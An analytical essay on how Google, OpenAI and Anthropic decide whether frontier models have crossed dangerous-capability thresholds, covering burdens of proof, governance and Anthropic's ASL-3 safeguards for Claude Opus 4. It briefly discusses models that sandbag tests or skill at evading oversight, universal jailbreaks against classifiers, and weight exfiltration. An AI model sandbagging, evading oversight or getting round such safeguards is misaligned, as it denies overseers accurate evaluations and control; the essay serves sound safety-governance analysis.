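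This definition is older than the TCLs. Google used almost the same words in February 2025 for its first critical level on deceptive AI, and planned to respond with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. In April 2026 Google made the ability a TCL, a lower category that doesn't require a safety case, but added explicit rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The exploratory misalignment levels in version 3.0 had lacked such rules. The GovAI analysis still calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

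Google's framework has no TCL for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. A model that could help criminals carry out more of the smaller attacks they already attempt would not reach any of the framework's levels unless the harm became severe.

### Alerts in the Gemini models

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro separately for cyber autonomy, where the model carries out attacks itself, and cyber uplift, where it helps a person carry them out. The model crossed Google's alert threshold for uplift but reached neither critical level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, describes the tests.

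The autonomy tests were mainly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The easiest set, InterCode-CTF, was at undergraduate level. Google wrote a graduate-level set and took a professional-level one from Hack the Box, a training platform for security specialists. To test uplift, Google used a benchmark of key skills, which the Future of Life Institute describes as eight challenges covering reconnaissance (finding out about a target), developing tools, using tools, and operational security (avoiding detection).

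Under the Google framework then in force, a model reached the critical level for uplift only if it cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI tools. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, divided equally among the four skills. A model that did three of the four for free would still leave $250,000 to pay, only a fourfold reduction. To bring the cost down to $100,000, it would also have to do 60% of the remaining work for free. A model can therefore do well on many separate challenges and still be below the critical level, because the work it does badly soon accounts for most of the cost.

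This makes it plausible that Google was right both to issue an alert and to conclude that the model had not reached the critical level. That second conclusion depends heavily on judgement, because the challenges measure whether a model can perform certain skills, and no score on them converts directly into the money and effort involved in a real attack, which is what the critical level is about.

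Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a public safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it had still not published one. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In May, Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and only one such report for each family of models. An alert can prompt useful work inside the company even if nothing is published. But people outside can't check whether Google responded in time if they learn of an alert long after the model is in use.

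Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, covers another model in the same family, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. Deep Think reached a different alert threshold, the one for CBRN weapons. At the time, a model reached the relevant critical level if it gave a poorly resourced person significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, enough to substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. The alert required Google to assess how close Deep Think was to this level and to form a response plan. Most such plans centre on safeguards against misuse and theft.

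Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' policies, the newer model had greater cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro but did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level. Google said that it was continuing to deploy safeguards in this area. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card also compares the two models on ordinary safety tests, but these measure how well a model follows Google's content policies, and scores can improve while the model becomes more useful to an attacker.

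By then three successive Pro models had crossed a cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level. This doesn't make the first alert wrong, since Google said only that a model *might* reach the critical level soon, but alerts become less informative with repetition. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, yet both had the same status. To see how much had changed, readers need the underlying scores and Google's estimate of how far each model was from the critical level.

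Readers also need to know whether the definition of the critical level has changed. Google says it sharpened its definitions in September 2025. By April 2026, a model reached the critical level for cyber uplift if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes a model's help look larger because it no longer includes the AI tools attackers had in 2024. Requiring severe harm, however, may make the level harder to reach. A result below the critical level therefore need not mean the same thing for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for a model tested under the current rules.

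Google published far more about its next major model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the critical level and the TCL for CBRN weapons and loss of control. It assesses cyberattacks and manipulation only against critical levels, because they have no TCL. Google also describes outside testing, monitoring after release, action against users' accounts and a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. It tested how much cyber and CBRN misuse the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

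The report runs to 217 pages, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the documents, *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often met scores with no way to tell what they meant. A published pass mark would help by showing readers how close the model had come. Mowshowitz also notes that, in the summary of its frontier safety assessment, Google cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds.

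That result is more worrying than the earlier cyber alerts, because when Google cannot rule out a threshold, the model may already be over it. Google had concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the critical level but below it. The April 2026 framework has rules for models that have reached none of the levels and for models that have reached one, but its rules on acceptable risk include no separate category for a model whose status remains uncertain.

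## Who must prove what when results are inconclusive

A rule-in standard requires stronger safeguards only if there is proof that a model has the dangerous capability, while a rule-out standard requires them unless there is proof that it doesn't. The two standards can therefore lead to opposite decisions when test results are inconclusive, though they lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong.

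### The same score under two standards

Suppose a developer counts a model as over its cyber threshold if the model completes a certain attack exercise at least half the time. A model succeeds in two of ten attempts, so the best estimate of its success rate is 20%, well below 50%.

Ten attempts is a small sample, though. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still score 2 or lower in about 5.5% of such tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate consistent with the result at that confidence level, is about 50.7%, so a developer that wants 95% confidence can't rule out that the model is above the threshold. It can't show that the model is above the threshold either, because the corresponding lower bound is about 3.7%.

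Under a rule-in standard, the developer would release this model with ordinary safeguards, while a rule-out standard would require it to add the stronger ones before releasing the model. The table shows, for tests of different lengths, which scores lead to the same decision under both standards and which lead to different ones.

| Attempts | Scores that show a rate below 50% | Scores on which the standards conflict | Scores that show a rate above 50% | Highest rate left open by a score of zero |
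|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 | 26% |
| 30 | 0–10 | 11–19 | 20–30 | 10% |
| 100 | 0–41 | 42–58 | 59–100 | 3% |

The last column matters when even a low success rate would be dangerous. A model that fails all 30 attempts might still succeed 10% of the time, and at that rate an attacker who could try 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a 1% success rate would take 299 consecutive failures, which is feasible for an automated exercise but not for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

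The two standards also affect how much testing is in a developer's interest. Under a rule-out standard, a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards gains by testing more, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail to clear the standard 62% of the time with ten attempts but only 3% of the time with 30. Under a rule-in standard, the developer gains by testing less, because ten attempts would expose a model with a true rate of 70% only 15% of the time, while 30 attempts would expose it 73% of the time.

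These figures account only for chance. They assume that the attempts are independent and that the exercise resembles a real attack, and they don't correct for tests that understate a model's ability.

### What the two errors cost

A 95% confidence level is a convention. A developer could instead weigh the harm from a false alarm, *F*, against the harm from a missed danger, *M*. By the rule given earlier, it should apply safeguards when *p*, the probability that the model is over the threshold, exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, this cutoff is 1%.

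To get *p* from a test score, the developer also needs a prior estimate of how capable the model is likely to be. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, 2 successes in 10 attempts leave about a 3.3% chance that the true rate is above 50%. That is enough to justify safeguards if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, but not if it is 19 times as bad, when *p* has to exceed 5%. If the previous model succeeded in 4 of 8 attempts, and staff treat those attempts as equally good evidence about the new model, the chance rises to about 8.4%, which justifies safeguards at either ratio.

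Vague thresholds make *p* harder to estimate. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. Two people who agree on everything the model can do could still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

People also disagree about *M*. According to the same critique, biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes for a model the company hosts itself, because someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. OpenAI, however, tracks only dangers whose severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If the first misuse anyone notices is an engineered virus, the company will be withdrawing the model too late to prevent the harm.

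A developer may also consider a mistake less harmful if similar models are already available elsewhere. Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer relies on it, each can treat its own mistake as minor while together they make the danger widespread.

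Google also gives weight to *F*. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected risk and to balance safety with innovation. For its critical cyber level, it recommends only moderately strong security for the model's weights. It argues that defenders can also automate their work, and that the benefits of stricter measures would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

The developer bears most of *F*, while most of *M* falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore want more evidence of danger before applying safeguards than the public would. The formula also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the 1% figure rises to about 2%.

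### Anthropic's version 2 showing

Anthropic wrote the clearest rule-out standard of the three companies in version 2 of its policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026.

The previous policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. In version 2, Anthropic replaced them with an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that the model was far enough below each threshold. Its stated reasons were that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be much stricter than the danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one in advance.

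To make this case, Anthropic first had to identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm. It also had to argue convincingly that it had not left out any other route with substantial risk. This is demanding because a company cannot prove it has thought of every danger by listing the ones it has examined.

Anthropic then had to show, with strong evidence from tests, that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain the results and check that a low score reflected the model's limits, not a fault in the test. They also had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. They ran these tests on versions of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the model. Finally, they had to forecast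 how much results might improve before the next full assessment.

Anthropic let failure on easier work rule out both of its AI research thresholds. It reasoned that a model unable to independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours could not automate a researcher's whole job either. This makes it much easier to prove that a capability is absent, but only until models can do those tasks.

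If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the Capability Threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and then confirm that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If it could not do that either, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

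The check for ASL-4 was also a rule-out test, but failing it would have been much harder to deal with because Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. A company can treat a model with inconclusive results as over a threshold only if it knows what protections that threshold requires.

The wording also left room for judgement. Anthropic did not attach probabilities to terms such as "strong evidence", "unlikely" and "compelling case". In a footnote, it acknowledged that for a long period models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold, but that it still could not rule out the risk and so would "choose" to apply the safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that the policy required higher safeguards for a model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, but also that it "allows us to err on the side of caution".

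These statements are compatible if the option applies before an assessment is finished and the duty applies once it has failed. But outsiders need to know which one a company is relying on, because they can accuse it of breaking its policy if it doesn't apply safeguards it has a duty to apply, but not if it is free to decide each time.

Anthropic's policy since February 2026 keeps the burden of proof mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It commits to meeting this standard itself only in certain competitive situations. For example, it will delay development and release as needed if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will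 last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The new thresholds differ in how much proof they require. An AI system reaches the misalignment threshold if it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, which is close to a rule-out standard. The threshold for automated research is closer to a rule-in standard because it requires a positive finding. Anthropic must determine that a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons likely related to automation.

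### Judgement at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI bases its decision on "holistic judgment" and "the totality of available evidence", including the test scores and how reliable the tests were. Its framework does not set a burden of proof. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 10 on a test with a 50% cutoff. The Safety Advisory Group could find that the model is below the capability threshold because the best estimate is only 20%. It could also request more tests, or find that the model has crossed the threshold because other evidence points that way.

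Some parts of the framework favor caution. If a model sandbags, meaning it does worse on tests than it would in real use, OpenAI suggests finding a testing method that overcomes this or relying on a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The company also says it allows for the possibility that users will get more out of a model than its testers did. But it doesn't say how large this allowance should be, or require the group to treat a model as over the threshold if the allowance would put it there.

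OpenAI sets a clearer burden of proof for safeguards than for capability findings. Once a model has reached High capability, the Advisory Group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't require confidence in a finding that a model is below the threshold. If that finding is mistaken, nobody has to examine the safeguards for that danger.

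Under this framework, OpenAI may apply safeguards when a model might be over a threshold, but it doesn't have to. It has used this option, including for Astra in August 2026. This flexibility lets the Advisory Group respond to evidence that no test anticipated, but a later panel could, without breaking any rule, decide not to act on the same evidence.

Google considers a model acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached none of Google's capability levels, and requires further steps if it indicates that the model has reached one. Google doesn't say how strong the indication must be in either case, so the decision depends on analysis that Google admits is partly subjective.

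Google calls for caution in how it tests for misuse, because attackers may work harder to bring out a model's abilities than Google's own staff do. It relaxes this for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. For misalignment, Google can accept the risk of a model skilled at evading oversight if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. This requires Google to be confident about how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

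### Who decides and who can overrule them

The people who judge whether the evidence is strong enough can matter as much as the standard. The table lists who decides under each policy.

| Policy | Is precaution required when the evidence is inconclusive? | Who decides? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Yes, if Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody |
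| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only in certain competitive situations, though the ASL-3 weapons safeguards stay in place | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, it is an option | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board |
| Google, version 3.1 | No, it is an option | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The framework doesn't specify |

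Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reads version 2 as letting this officer and a second official only approve or reject a report arguing that a model is below a threshold. On this reading, the safeguards apply automatically if staff can't produce a convincing report, which makes it easier to act under uncertainty because the officials don't have to declare the model dangerous. But the same officials judge whether the report is convincing, so the rule constrains them only as far as they are willing to reject a weak argument.

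Under version 2, before releasing a model, Anthropic had to share the decision with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the policy. Under the current policy, Anthropic shares decisions about its Risk Reports with them promptly after the two officials approve the reports. But the board and the Trust must now explicitly approve a decision to proceed when it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk given other companies' models. The Trust can also require an outside review of a report, and it approves the reviewers. This gives the Trust more influence over the quality of the argument, but not a general veto over releases.

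OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who usually serve one-year terms. Leadership can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action, which is the clearest power to overrule in any of the three companies' policies.

According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, the Advisory Group and the board are unlikely to object to what the leadership wants, or to succeed if they do. The critique contains no example of a failed objection under the framework. But the worry is reasonable given how OpenAI appoints the group, since members who often delayed releases might not be reappointed. A rule-out standard would help them because they could point to a missing proof instead of persuading the chief executive that the model was dangerous.

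### Objections to rule-out defaults

The main objection to a rule-out default is that proving a capability absent is very hard. Anthropic argues this from its own experience. It found a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, and ruling out its threshold for automating entry-level research had also come to involve more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the purpose of testing is to set an upper limit on a model's ability. It proposes adding a safety buffer to the score, based on a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better methods. For example, if a model succeeds in 20% of a large number of attempts and better methods might double that, the developer can treat its success rate as 40% and still conclude that the model is below a 50% threshold. This works only if the developer has good evidence for the doubling,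 and Anthropic lacked such evidence for its own 6x buffer. The proposal is sound in principle, but for now it moves much of the uncertainty from the score to the size of the buffer.

A rule-out default may also flag every strong model, which would make the flag uninformative. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But because it was applying safeguards without knowing whether its models had passed the thresholds, it could tell them only that it hadn't ruled out the danger, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstration of it.

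Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop better filters for weapons-related requests, and that it was able to apply the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. A flag can therefore protect the public even if it does little to persuade other companies. Developers could avoid some confusion by stating whether they have shown that a model is over a threshold or have only failed to show that it is below.

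This reply is weaker at higher thresholds, where safeguards cost more. Anthropic says some of the protections it once planned for future models might be impossible without collective action. It cites a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. If the loss from a false alarm grew tenfold and the loss from a missed danger did not, the 1% figure in the earlier example would rise to about 9%. But if both losses grew tenfold, the figure would stay at 1%, so expensive safeguards alone do not justify a weaker standard.

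The loss of useful access is the objection closest to Google's emphasis on proportionality. A biologist studying vaccines may ask many of the same questions as someone trying to make a weapon, and a filter that can't tell them apart will block both. To limit this, Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at long chains of help with weapons work, not at single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Its current policy also lets trusted users obtain exemptions. These choices reduce *F*, but outsiders can't judge by how much because Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many legitimate requests the filters still block.

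Anthropic's strongest objection to an unconditional duty, made in its current policy, is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will determine the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The objection applies mainly to rules that would stop development, and it gives little reason to avoid safeguards that let a company keep releasing models, as the ASL-3 safeguards did.

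GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* broadly defends the change, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate countermeasures. Anthropic's countermeasures are mainly published Risk Reports and safety goals, which GovAI notes still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

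## Provisional ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. At the same time it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was far enough below the company's threshold for weapons. The rule-out standard then in its policy therefore required the stronger safeguards, even though Anthropic had not determined that the model was over the threshold.

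A model reached this threshold, called CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed these people had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. It compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with 2023 online resources.

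### Preparing before the results

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 safeguards after it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stayed under ASL-2 but did better than earlier models on proxy tests for biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The company wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to improve them through use.

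Anthropic was already working on the ASL-3 measures around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, when it said that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing them in time.

This preparation greatly reduced the downside of a precautionary decision. If a developer gets a borderline result but needs four more months to build the safeguards, a false alarm would cost it four months of sales, so its staff have a strong reason to argue that the model is safe. If the safeguards are already running, a false alarm means only that the developer uses some extra computing power and wrongly blocks some questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) would also have required an unprepared company to pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security.

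Preparing early also makes it harder to tell how much the tests influenced the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied the two models, presents the safeguards as a result of failing to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But Anthropic also says it decided soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to use them on its next top model. Both accounts can be true if the tests gave Anthropic no reason to change its plan. In that case, the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if it had gotten the same results without safeguards ready.

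### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training. Different snapshots did best in different subjects, so Anthropic took the cautious approach of giving its decision-makers the highest scores any snapshot achieved. The public system card mostly gives scores for the final models and leaves out some results that Anthropic considers sensitive, so the decision-makers may have seen more worrying figures than outsiders did.

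The Frontier Red Team wrote up the findings, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticized them before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision.

The table shows the tests that Anthropic used for CBRN-3.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8×: acceptable risk. 5× or more: significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
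| Long virology task 1 | Below 50%: rules out. Above 80%: rules in | 83% | 55% | Below Sonnet 4 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% | Below Sonnet 4 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
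| Laboratory biology questions (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | None; experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm | Similar to Sonnet 4 |

The uplift trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

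The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each model group's score by the control group's. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, below the 2.8× threshold, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's standard, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out CBRN-3.

The small size of the groups supports this judgement. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, so the uplift would have been exactly 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5%. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have been enough to produce that average. Anthropic also reports a margin of ±13 points on each average. If these are 95% margins, the true uplift could be anywhere from roughly 1.4× to 4.4×.

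Anthropic associated the upper mark, a 5× uplift, with significant added risk, but it may have been impossible for any model to reach. The research organization Epoch AI points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a 5× uplift over a control score of 25% would require a score of 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift in this trial was 4×. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether scores could exceed 100%.

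Every participant's plan also had at least one critical failure, which suggests that even the group with Opus 4 was some way from a workable plan. But participants had only two days, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's definition have up to a year and might find and correct some of their mistakes. On the other hand, the test could overstate how useful the model would be in practice, because writing a plan doesn't require materials or laboratory skill. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

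On the long virology tasks, Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one task and scored between the rule-out and rule-in marks on the other. Anthropic developed these multi-step tasks with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. The scores reflect the best of five attempts, which raises them considerably. If each attempt at the second task had the same independent chance of success, Opus 4's 72% over five attempts would correspond to about 22% on a single attempt, and Sonnet 4's 63.5% to about 18%. Counting the best attempt is reasonable if an attacker can recognize a correct answer, which a novice often can't do.

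Anthropic learned less from the virology questions with images, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Anthropic called the test saturated. Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, because the highest score by any model at the time was 43.8%. The test could no longer help Anthropic rule out that a model had reached the threshold, since every recent model passed the mark. But it could still show which models were better at virology and by how much, so a higher mark might have made it useful again.

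Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the 33 bioweapons questions. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because people had graded the answers. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline in three of the four parts Anthropic used, but scored well below it on interpreting figures.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience red-teamed the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

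### Why the threshold stayed open

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4 passed the mark on one long virology task and on the image questions, but not on the other tests with a fixed mark. Anthropic gives no formula for combining the results. Its explanation relies mainly on how Opus 4 compared with Sonnet 3.7: it performed better on the virology tasks, used tools better and had more concerning red-teaming sessions. Anthropic also notes that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold.

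For these models, Anthropic concentrated on tests meant to show that a model had not reached a capability threshold. This was a sensible use of limited time under its policy, but the results were therefore unlikely to establish that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in an outside review of eight AI developers' biological tests. It found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Epoch AI considers low scores on question sets a good sign that a model adds little risk, but finds high scores hard to interpret. This matches Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity".

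Skeptics of the danger emphasize physical skill learned by doing experiments and access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that the tests mostly leave out. Epoch AI thinks the skeptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. It also notes that many people already have access to laboratories. Laboratory trials would address these objections better than more question sets, though a trial could mislead if its task were too simple or it ended too soon.

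Epoch AI also notes that developers have an incentive to test too little or to understate the danger they find, because a worrying result creates extra work. Anthropic's decision went against this incentive, which makes it somewhat more credible. However, the decision does not show that Opus 4 was unusually dangerous. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable, according to Epoch AI, but nobody had published its result on Anthropic's uplift trial.

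Almost all of the published weapons evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only general measures and guidance. The two institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but the system card doesn't include their results.

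### The models and levels Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Deloitte's red-teamers found that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and its uplift was only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7's.

The virology results weaken this conclusion. A score below 50% would have ruled out the threshold, but Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range where Anthropic required further evaluation. Anthropic correctly described the model as below the 80% rule-in mark, but that did not meet the burden of proof in its policy. The uplift trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Even for that snapshot, if the reported margins are 95% margins, the true uplift could have been as high as about 3×, just above the acceptable level.

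The virology scores warranted further evaluation, and the red-teaming and the uplift trial can serve as that evaluation. Both suggest a modest improvement, so Anthropic was probably right about Sonnet 4. But its statement that the model "did not approach" the thresholds of concern implies less uncertainty than Anthropic accepted. The company planned more tests after release and did not expect them to change the result.

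Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. The weapons threshold for these, CBRN-4, was the one for state programmes that it had added in March 2025. Anthropic defined it as enabling a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. It used three kinds of evidence:

- SecureBio's questions on creative biology, all about harmless organisms, gave average scores of 0.45 for Opus 4 and 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. This difference is well within the margins of error.
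- On six computational biology tasks developed with the AI company Faculty, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four. On the other two, many answers scored above it.
- A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4 for two days. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

Most of this evidence shows that Opus 4 resembled its predecessor, which Anthropic had already judged to be far below CBRN-4. Anthropic recognized that if each model is only slightly better than the last, a model can eventually cross a threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. The company therefore did not treat the creative biology scores as strong evidence. Those questions had no clear pass mark, and SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 10%, far below all three models.

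Anthropic also used average scores here, whereas it used the best of several attempts in the virology tasks. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question would have raised Opus 4's score from 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic argued that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is a good reason to use the average, but it is weaker for a state programme, whose scientists could test promising answers in a laboratory.

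On the computational tasks, models could sometimes score highly without doing original work, by finding published answers or recalling them from training. The high scores on two of these tasks are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they seem. The case that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold was plausible, but it depended heavily on one specialist's judgement and on tests that Anthropic considered hard to interpret.

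### Safeguards on use

Anthropic assumed in its threat model that an attacker would need help over a long period and many conversations, so it focused on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions.

The main protection was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. To build them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the filters to distinguish them.

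In a test of simple harmful requests on many subjects, Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The overall change was small because the filters covered only a narrow subject. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the filters on, they blocked all the harmful answers. But these were single, direct requests, and a determined attacker would try to disguise theirs. Outside researchers and other testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix.

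Anthropic therefore added ways to find and repair failures after release. Slower monitoring systems look for harmful conversations that the filters missed. They can be more accurate because they don't work in real time, but they can't stop an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic also pays researchers to report universal jailbreaks and works with specialist firms that look for them on public forums and black markets. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it generates many similar examples and retrains a filter on them, aiming to fix the problem within days or weeks. This delay would matter a lot if one answer could enable an attack, but less if an attacker needs months of help, as Anthropic assumes.

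The filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold applied to all CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not intend the ASL-3 measures to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold commonly available facts (its example was the chemical formula for sarin).

### Security for the weights

Someone who stole the weights could run Opus 4 without these filters. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to prevent such theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval, and the access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need additional review.

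Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual security measure. A large model's weights take time to copy, and limiting outgoing traffic makes stealing them slower. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, which gives staff much longer to notice and stop the theft. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

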